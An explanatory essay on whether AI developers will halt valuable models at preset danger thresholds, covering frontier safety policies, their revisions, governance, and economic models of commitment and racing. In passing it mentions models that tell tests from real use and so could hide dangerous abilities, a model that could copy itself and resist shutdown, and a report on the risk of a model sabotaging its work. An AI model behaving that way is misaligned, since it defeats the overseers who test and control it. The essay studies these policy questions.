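# Will AI developers halt a valuable model when it crosses a preset danger threshold?

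## What is a danger threshold, and what counts as halting a model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer trains one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model can write, program, answer questions across the sciences and carry out long tasks on its own. The developer doesn't choose these abilities one at a time, and a model that gets better at biology in general also tends to get better at the parts of biology that matter for weapons. The developer tests the model during or after training to find out how far this has gone.

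Since 2023, several AI developers have published frontier safety policies, which are rules for handling severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, chosen in advance, that require a response. The response is usually a set of safeguards to reduce the risk, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, and protecting its weights from theft. If the safeguards fall short, many policies call for a halt, which means stopping the model's training, internal use, release or continued service. A company that halts a model loses revenue and perhaps a lead over rivals, so outsiders have more reason to doubt this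 promise than any other in the policy.

### From a test result to a response

These policies are built from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying release or development if it needs more time to add them.

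Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Very few people have the skill to make such a weapon, and fewer still of those want to. A model that could coach a novice through the work would remove the skill barrier. So Karnofsky describes a hypothetical novice with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The Anthropic and OpenAI policy texts collected in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describe much the same person, referring to people with a basic technical background.

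The "then" half sets two requirements. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting the advice, and it must store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. Both are necessary because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model, or even keep it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development earlier, when the warning signs appear.

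The ideal experiment to test whether a model has crossed the threshold would give the model to a group of novices, give a control group only textbooks and a search engine, and compare how many weapons each group made. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model, using a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. These studies are slow and expensive, so most testing in 2024 was much simpler, often sets of questions about biology and chemistry that were easier than making a weapon.

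A model that fails an easy test, such as a biology quiz, almost certainly cannot coach a novice through the whole process, but passing is only weak evidence that it can, and models now pass. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The uplift studies it reviews had mixed results. One found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon, while earlier ones, with small samples and weaker models, found little or no effect. In 2025, several developers could neither show that a new model had crossed the threshold nor rule it out.

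Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance. Tests will understate the ability of a model that refuses every question about pathogens, so developers test versions that rarely refuse and give them extra tools. Even then, under OpenAI's policy, a single round of testing counts only as a lower bound on what the model can do. Models have also begun to distinguish tests from real use, which Bengio and colleagues warn could let a dangerous ability go undetected. One remedy is for the developer to leave a buffer by starting the response when tests suggest that the ability is close, without waiting for proof.

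Somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because most thresholds are verbal descriptions and test scores are only indirect evidence. The descriptions also differ between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording for cyberattacks. OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much additional harm to expect from it, so the same model could cross the lower of OpenAI's thresholds without crossing Google DeepMind's. Companies also rely heavily on their own private tests, so outsiders have little means of checking the decision.

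### Where the policies came from

METR introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic published the first policy that September, and OpenAI followed before the end of the year. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and to name the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published policies. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still counted twelve in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework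 at three prominent developers, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.

### Five ways to stop

People use "pause" and "halt" for several actions that cost a developer very different amounts. A developer can take the following actions, listed roughly from least to most expensive.

1. Delay a release. The company has a finished model and keeps it back while engineers improve the safeguards. It forgoes sales for that period but can usually go on using the model itself. Amazon's policy goes this far and no further: it promises not to deploy a model over the threshold until adequate safeguards exist, and METR found no condition in it for halting development.

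2. Restrict who gets which abilities. The model goes out, but only to vetted customers, or with one dangerous subject closed off. In 2026 Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release after the model proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. A restricted model can still earn money.

3. Stop internal use. Developers put their newest models to work on their own code and research, so this slows the next model as well as the current one. The public may never notice it. Google DeepMind's policy covers part of this ground: for models that could greatly speed up AI research, a governance body must approve the safety argument before large-scale use inside the company.

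4. Stop training. The company gives up, for a time, on making the model more capable, and whatever it planned to sell next slips too. The usual reason is security. A half-trained model with dangerous abilities is already worth stealing, so the policy of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, requires a pause in further capabilities development if the company cannot achieve the necessary protection.

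5. Withdraw a model already on sale. By then customers have built products on it, and revenue stops at once. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 provided for this as a last resort, with a weaker model taking the withdrawn one's place. If the problem lay in security, the company was to delete the weights, which destroys the asset altogether. METR's *Published company policies* dates the replacement of that version to February 2026.

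The order is approximate, since a year's delay may well cost more than a weekend's withdrawal. The form of release also matters, because a developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to download cannot take the copies back. The decision before release is therefore close to final for an open model.

A report that a company "paused" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it stopped, for which models, for how long, and what would let it resume. The word covers both holding back one product for two weeks and refusing to train anything as capable as the current model until security improves, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required in some circumstances. It gained another use in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. A company can support this kind of pause for years without stopping anything, because as the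 Future of Life Institute points out, the proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms.

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies' policies include both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The policy of Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes neither.

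### Crossing a threshold does not by itself require a halt

Under most policies, a developer must halt only when a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer lacks the safeguards required at that threshold. News reports often fail to distinguish between crossing the threshold, lacking the safeguards, and halting.

Suppose the developer concludes that its new model could coach the novice to make the weapon. It hires a red team, a group of testers who attack the safeguards. If they fail to extract the dangerous advice and the model's weights are secure, the developer may sell the model without breaking its commitment. If they keep getting through, the same commitment obliges the developer to hold the model back until the safeguards improve. The headline "AI model crosses bioweapons threshold" would be accurate in both cases.

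Several releases in 2025 followed the permissive path. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, all with heightened protections, after tests gave an early warning or could not rule out the dangerous ability. Whether these releases broke promises depends on whether the safeguards were good enough, not merely on whether the models were near or over the threshold. A halt can also occur with no threshold involved. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security.

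Some policies depart from the usual pattern. OpenAI's has an upper tier, "Critical", for abilities that would create a new kind of threat, and the 2025 version requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Magic, a small developer of coding models, promised to halt development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before it had proper danger tests ready. The Seoul text permits further development and deployment only if the risk that remains after safeguards stays below the threshold. A well-protected model could therefore be over a company's capability threshold but under the Seoul one.

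Under the two-part condition, a developer that would rather not halt a model can find either that the model has not crossed the threshold or that the safeguards suffice. Either finding may be honest, but the company generally makes both itself. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve policies, concluded that vague commitments made it difficult to predict what a company would decide or to determine afterwards whether it had complied.

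### Why compare AI developers with banks?

Bank supervisors faced a similar problem decades earlier. They also had preset danger levels, expressed as a capital ratio (a bank's own funds as a percentage of its assets), and dealt with firms that were costly to close. In the 1980s, American supervisors left many insolvent savings and loans, a type of mortgage lender, open for years. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that required set steps at set capital levels. Historians can now trace what happened before and after the rule became mandatory, a record that AI does not yet have. The comparison with AI is limited because a capital ratio is a number that an outside official can check, while an AI developer mostly judges its own model against a description in words.

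## What do developers promise to do at a threshold, and how have the promises changed?

In OpenAI's 21-page policy, the instruction to halt development takes up three table entries, one for each kind of danger the company tracks. Much therefore depends on a few words, who applies them, and who can change them. The table below gives the main halt conditions of seven developers. Companies revise these policies often, so each entry applies to the version named, and some of the 2025 versions may have been replaced.

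| Developer and version | What must stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026), amended to May 2026 | Development, but only if Anthropic judges that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | The company's leaders |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release at the High level, until safeguards suffice; development at the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
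| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Release, until reviewers accept the argument that the model is safe | A corporate governance body |
| Meta, February 2025 | Release at the high-risk level; development at the critical level | Senior leaders |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Development and release, if the company cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Release only | Senior leaders |
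| xAI, August 2025 | A running system, if leaving it on would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of catastrophe | The company |

Each company can amend its own policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers twelve policies and finds it unclear, for most of them, who has the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's policy is unusually explicit on this point, and Anthropic's has changed the most.

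### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known pathogen. OpenAI may keep developing such a model under strong security, but may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The upper threshold, Critical, covers new kinds of threat, such as helping an expert develop a new pathogen comparable to the most dangerous known ones. If a model reaches it, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

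Read literally, the word "specified" would let OpenAI end the halt by writing down what adequate safeguards would be, before building any of them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is in development, so it probably meant to require more than a written description. But the 2025 text contains no Critical standard. Its appendix describes measures for the High level only, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the revision, notes that the responses at Critical were not yet specified. Outsiders would therefore have no standard for judging whether a halt had ended too early.

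OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The announcement still linked to the 2025 framework.

The Critical threshold for self-improvement has a different weakness: a model may reach it late. One test is whether the model has let OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would amount to fifteen months of progress before the model met the test. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but gives no task or score that would show when an agent qualifies.

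The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, allowed further development only if a model's risk, after safeguards, scored "high" or lower. The 2025 revision replaced the score with the duty to specify safeguards, and it shortened the list of dangers that can lead to a halt. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, along with autonomous replication (a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown). OpenAI said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that its account of how replication would cause harm was still immature. Both reasons are respectable, but under the 2025 text, a model that could copy itself and resist shutdown would not trigger a halt on that ground alone. The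 listed response is to make replication a tracked category.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reads the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The panel can find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones, but its recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". It cannot block a release by refusing to finish its review, because the leadership may decide without it.

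OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, and only the board can reverse it or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. On paper, the board's power to reverse decisions is stronger than any power the advisory panel has.

As with releases, the panel makes a recommendation on amendments and the leadership decides. A chief executive facing a costly halt therefore has three ways to avoid it without openly defying the framework. The company can conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold, accept the remaining risk, or change the rule. The board could object to any of these, but the framework doesn't require its consent in advance.

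OpenAI sets scores in advance, called indicative thresholds, on its automated tests, but a model that exceeds them does not automatically count as having crossed the capability threshold. A panel can order deeper research, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts, and its conclusion is to reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This discretion is sensible if the automated tests are crude, and they often are, but it also means that no score obliges anyone to stop.

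### What happens when a rival goes first

OpenAI also writes in its framework that if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm the release. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

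The clause concerns safeguards and does not mention halts, but it can remove the reason for one. If the requirement drops, safeguards that used to fall short may be enough.

The argument for such a clause is about marginal risk. Once anyone can get weapons advice from a careless company's model, a second source adds little danger, and a careful company that holds its model back gives up a great deal to protect very few people. For one company facing one reckless rival, this seems right to me, but only as a comparison of what the company gives up with the harm it prevents.

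The clause works less well once several companies adopt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless developer blocks 40 percent of dangerous requests while its more careful rivals block 95 percent. Each rival could drop to 50 percent and truthfully report that it was still safer than the careless developer. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company applies it only to its own reduction, which may look small.

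OpenAI's advisory panel also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge an adjustment under the rival clause, but the framework does not require it to publicly acknowledge using this baseline.

Other developers have made similar allowances. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy had a footnote under which it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta included the comparison in its threshold, which depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic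 outcome. If a rival's model already enables that outcome, Meta's model may never reach the threshold, so Meta needs no clause about lowering safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors, as several companies do, could let standards weaken collectively over time.

### OpenAI's second policy and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI now has two policies. On 28 May 2026, it announced a governance framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

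OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework. It counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document also has stricter amendment rules. OpenAI must present material changes to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publish them with reasons within 30 days.

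The newer document is weaker on halting, though. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until the company has added enough safeguards. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the older policy's Critical definition almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development. OpenAI's strongest promise to stop is therefore in the policy it wrote for itself, although the document it wrote for regulators has the stricter procedure for changes.

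OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was under way and that most of the existing document dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026.

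OpenAI has since announced a sequence of safety reviews that its 2025 framework does not require for every frontier model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes a company statement of 18 November under which a model and its safeguards must pass one review before the model moves from research to employee use, and another before release to outside users. The new reviews may be stricter than the old halt clause, but until OpenAI publishes the criteria, outsiders cannot tell what result would make a model fail.

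### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic made the clearest early promise to stop. Its first policy, in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with required safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic committed to pause scaling (training more powerful models) or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the relevant level.

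Anthropic's promise applied regardless of what other developers did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. The board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

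Anthropic first revised its policy in October 2024, after a year of using it. In its online revision log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from other tests, and failed to design the tests in one area around the safety buffer that the policy described. It judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, which is plausible. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. It also added the footnote about rivals, so a much more ordinary event than a rogue state's recklessness could now justify weaker safeguards.

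Not every revision loosened the rules. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split its threshold for automated AI research in two, one for models that could do an entry-level researcher's work and one for models that could dramatically speed up progress.

The edit of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend. Anthropic was about to apply the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights from theft, for the first time. The standard already did not cover highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic amended a footnote to also exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The standard still covered basic insider risk, meaning risk from people without access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released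 Claude Opus 4 under the standard.

Anthropic called the change minor. The change is defensible, since employees who work with the weights every day are among the hardest people to guard against, and a standard aimed mainly at non-state attackers might reasonably exclude the most capable ones. But an employee with access to the weights is also an obvious person for a thief to recruit. The timing matters more than the technical merits, because Anthropic made the change just before the earlier wording could have had consequences. Under that wording, a failure to protect against these insiders would have put Anthropic in breach or obliged it to hold the model back.

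### Version 3.0 drops the unilateral pause

By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to show that its models were below the next threshold. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two levels for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

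When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it acknowledged what had gone wrong with its original plan. It had intended thresholds to make safeguards a condition of training and launching its own models. It had also planned to use the crossing of a threshold as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic thought the internal part had worked but the external part had not. The prospect of ASL-3 had pushed its engineers to build better filters for dangerous content, at a reasonable cost to the business. But models now passed most of the quick biology tests, and this evidence of danger was too weak to persuade anyone else to act. The company supported a large laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Meanwhile, US federal policy had turned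 towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that it had come to doubt that one company could meet the safeguards for ASL-4 and above, which it had never fully defined. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, on the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND judged such security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher ASLs loosely enough to pass, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

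Ambiguous tests made it harder to persuade governments, but the old rule still worked inside the company. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. Of these reasons, the last is decisive. If no company could secure a model well enough on its own, the 2023 promise would have required an indefinite pause, and Anthropic had made the promise for that situation.

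### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry.

According to TIME's report on the new version, Anthropic still promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Neither condition has a numerical threshold, and Anthropic judges whether each is met. A company in second place wouldn't have to delay under such a rule. The promise is weakest in a close race, because every company can then sincerely believe that it isn't clearly ahead.

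Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company grades its own progress. In April 2026 it reported meeting two of the goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both may be useful, but they measure the company's activity, and missing a goal would not require Anthropic to halt a model.

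The more substantial addition is the Risk Report, an assessment of the risk from its models that Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The report must explain how the models' abilities, the possible routes to harm and the safeguards fit together, and where Anthropic's own measures fall short of what it recommends for the industry. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report with little or no redaction, although none of Anthropic's models required this when the policy began. An outsider can learn far more from such a report than from a statement that a model is "ASL-3". But Anthropic now only has to disclose a gap between the required safeguards and the actual ones, which under the old policy was a reason to stop.

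The case for the change is that a pause by one company might achieve little. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals continued, dangerous models would still arrive, and Anthropic would have less money, fewer researchers and less influence to help make them safer. A promise that a company no longer expects to keep also misleads people who rely on it, so withdrawing it openly is better than breaking it later.

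But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. Anthropic's history also suggests that its promises affect other developers, since it credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months. If so, dropping the promise could plausibly lead rivals to weaken their own policies, though that effect would be hard to observe. Whatever its reasons, outsiders now know that Anthropic will reconsider a commitment once it sees what it would have to give up to keep it, and they should trust its next commitment less.

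Anthropic has amended the policy three times since. Version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, clarified that the company is free, as any company is, to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. It also clarified that the threshold for AI research refers to AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, approve the reviewers, and receive regular briefings. These powers make it harder for the company to hide a problem from its trustees, but they do not include a veto over a release. Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and was the latest version as of 1 July 2026.

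### How reviewers scored the promises

The broadest outside assessment of these texts, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, dates from December 2025, shortly before Anthropic's rewrite. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations and reasons.

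Their standard for halting asks a company to choose pairs of indicators, one measuring how dangerous a model is and the other how well its safeguards work. For each pair, the company should state how well the safeguards must work once the danger reaches a given level, and commit to pausing development or deployment if they fall short, until they meet that requirement. The researchers also ask for a stated risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm the company will accept. Without one, a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" has no fixed meaning, and a company can set its tolerance afterwards by declaring its existing safeguards sufficient.

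The policies scored badly on this measure. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, Cohere had the lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. For significant steps such as pausing development, most companies used wording like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which lets them do nothing without breaking a promise. On governance, seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, who in other industries can resist commercial pressure from inside the firm.

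A low score partly reflects a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. The researchers therefore also calculated that a company adopting the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

The scores measure only whether a commitment exists in writing, not its quality or whether the company keeps it, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and that outsiders often lacked the change logs needed to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic does publish such a log, so its retreat from the 2023 promise is much easier to trace than other companies' retreats.

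## Why might a developer that meant its promise fail to keep it?

A company can write a halt clause in good faith, keep the same leaders and values, and still prefer to continue when a model crosses the threshold. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when announced is no longer best for the planner when it is time to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even a government that wants the best for its citizens can face this problem.

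One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, so the government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they can work out that any government that cares about residents will protect them once the houses exist. So they build, and the government pays for the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Governments promise inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, it would be more efficient to let everyone copy it.

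Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that the government will make its later choices in the same way. But people's earlier actions depended on what they expected the government to do now. A government that takes those actions as fixed ignores this effect and ends up with a worse result than if it had bound itself in advance. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the reason for tying policymakers' hands is "not that they are stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

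A promise to halt benefits a developer before the developer has to keep it. Safety-minded researchers join, customers trust the developer, and legislators see less need for a law. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the developer has already hired the researchers and signed the customers, so halting would mostly bring costs. The developer also has less reason to halt than the government Kydland and Prescott describe, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

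### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm's new model has crossed a threshold, and its safeguards are not good enough. Halting would cost the firm $10 billion. Continuing carries a 1 percent chance of $2 trillion in harm, or $20 billion in expected harm. The firm would bear a fifth of that, through lawsuits and lost business, and the public would bear the rest. Breaking its promise would cost the firm another $3 billion in lost trust.

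| Choice | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Go on | $4 billion in harm + $3 billion in lost trust = $7 billion | $20 billion |

The firm does not halt, although halting would be better for society. It would halt only if the penalty for breaking its promise exceeded $6 billion, the difference between the cost of halting and the firm's own share of the harm.

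The promise may still have been sincere. Suppose it brought the firm $2 billion in goodwill and good recruits, and the firm saw a one-in-four chance of ever reaching the threshold. Compared with promising nothing, keeping its word would have an expected cost of a quarter of $6 billion, or $1.5 billion, so making and keeping the promise looked like a gain of $500 million. But once the model crosses the threshold, the firm already has the $2 billion, and it saves $3 billion by breaking its word.

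If the recruits and customers had foreseen that the firm would break its promise, they would have given it nothing in return, just as the house builders ignored the government's announcement about levees. A large enough penalty for breaking the promise would have made it believable, which would have helped the firm as well as the public. This gives a developer a reason to want someone else to enforce its policy.

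The result in this example depends on the estimated chance of catastrophe. A halt is better for society if that chance is above 0.5 percent, but the firm prefers to halt only if it is above 1.75 percent. Between those figures, the firm continues when it should halt. No existing test of a model can reliably distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk.

### If a rival would go ahead anyway

The case for halting is weaker if a competitor is close behind and would release a similar model without adequate safeguards. If 60 percent of the expected harm would happen even if the first firm halted, halting would avert only $8 billion of harm at a cost of $10 billion, and would no longer be clearly right even for society.

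Developers give this argument for making their promises conditional, as Anthropic did in version 3.0 of its policy. Anterola and colleagues quote the company describing safety as "a collective action problem". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but he proposes limits on the pace of progress only if companies in democratic countries adopt them together, with government support.

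The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the 60 percent figure. If only 40 percent of the harm would happen anyway, halting averts $12 billion and is worth its cost. Halting is worth it only when that share is below 50 percent, and the firm has to estimate the share from the little it knows about a competitor's unreleased models, safeguards and intentions. The firm also saves $10 billion if its estimate is above 50 percent.

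The argument also overlooks how competition affects the cost of halting. When a firm halts, some of its customers buy from the rival instead, so part of the firm's loss is not a loss to society. If $4 billion of the firm's $10 billion loss would become the rival's profit, halting costs society only $6 billion, and averting $8 billion of harm is still worth it. A company that counts the rival when it estimates the harm, but not when it estimates the cost, will continue in some cases where it should halt.

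The length of the halt also matters. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) likewise finds that a leading country can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, although a 12-month catch-up time is one of the model's inputs. These are judgements about countries, and two American companies may be much closer together. Still, they suggest that fear of a foreign rival is a weak reason to refuse a two-month delay for better safeguards, though a stronger reason to refuse an indefinite one.

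### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of this rivalry. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

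Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, at

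s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams brings the risk down to zero.

If two fully hostile teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster in the same example rises from 50 to 67 percent. The better team then chooses how safe to be based on the size of its lead, and it takes large risks when the lead is small. Anthropic's current promise to delay is also weakest when its lead is small.

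In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as research improves, and whenever the more advanced firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed forever is no longer stable, but advancing only as fast as the threshold rises is. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

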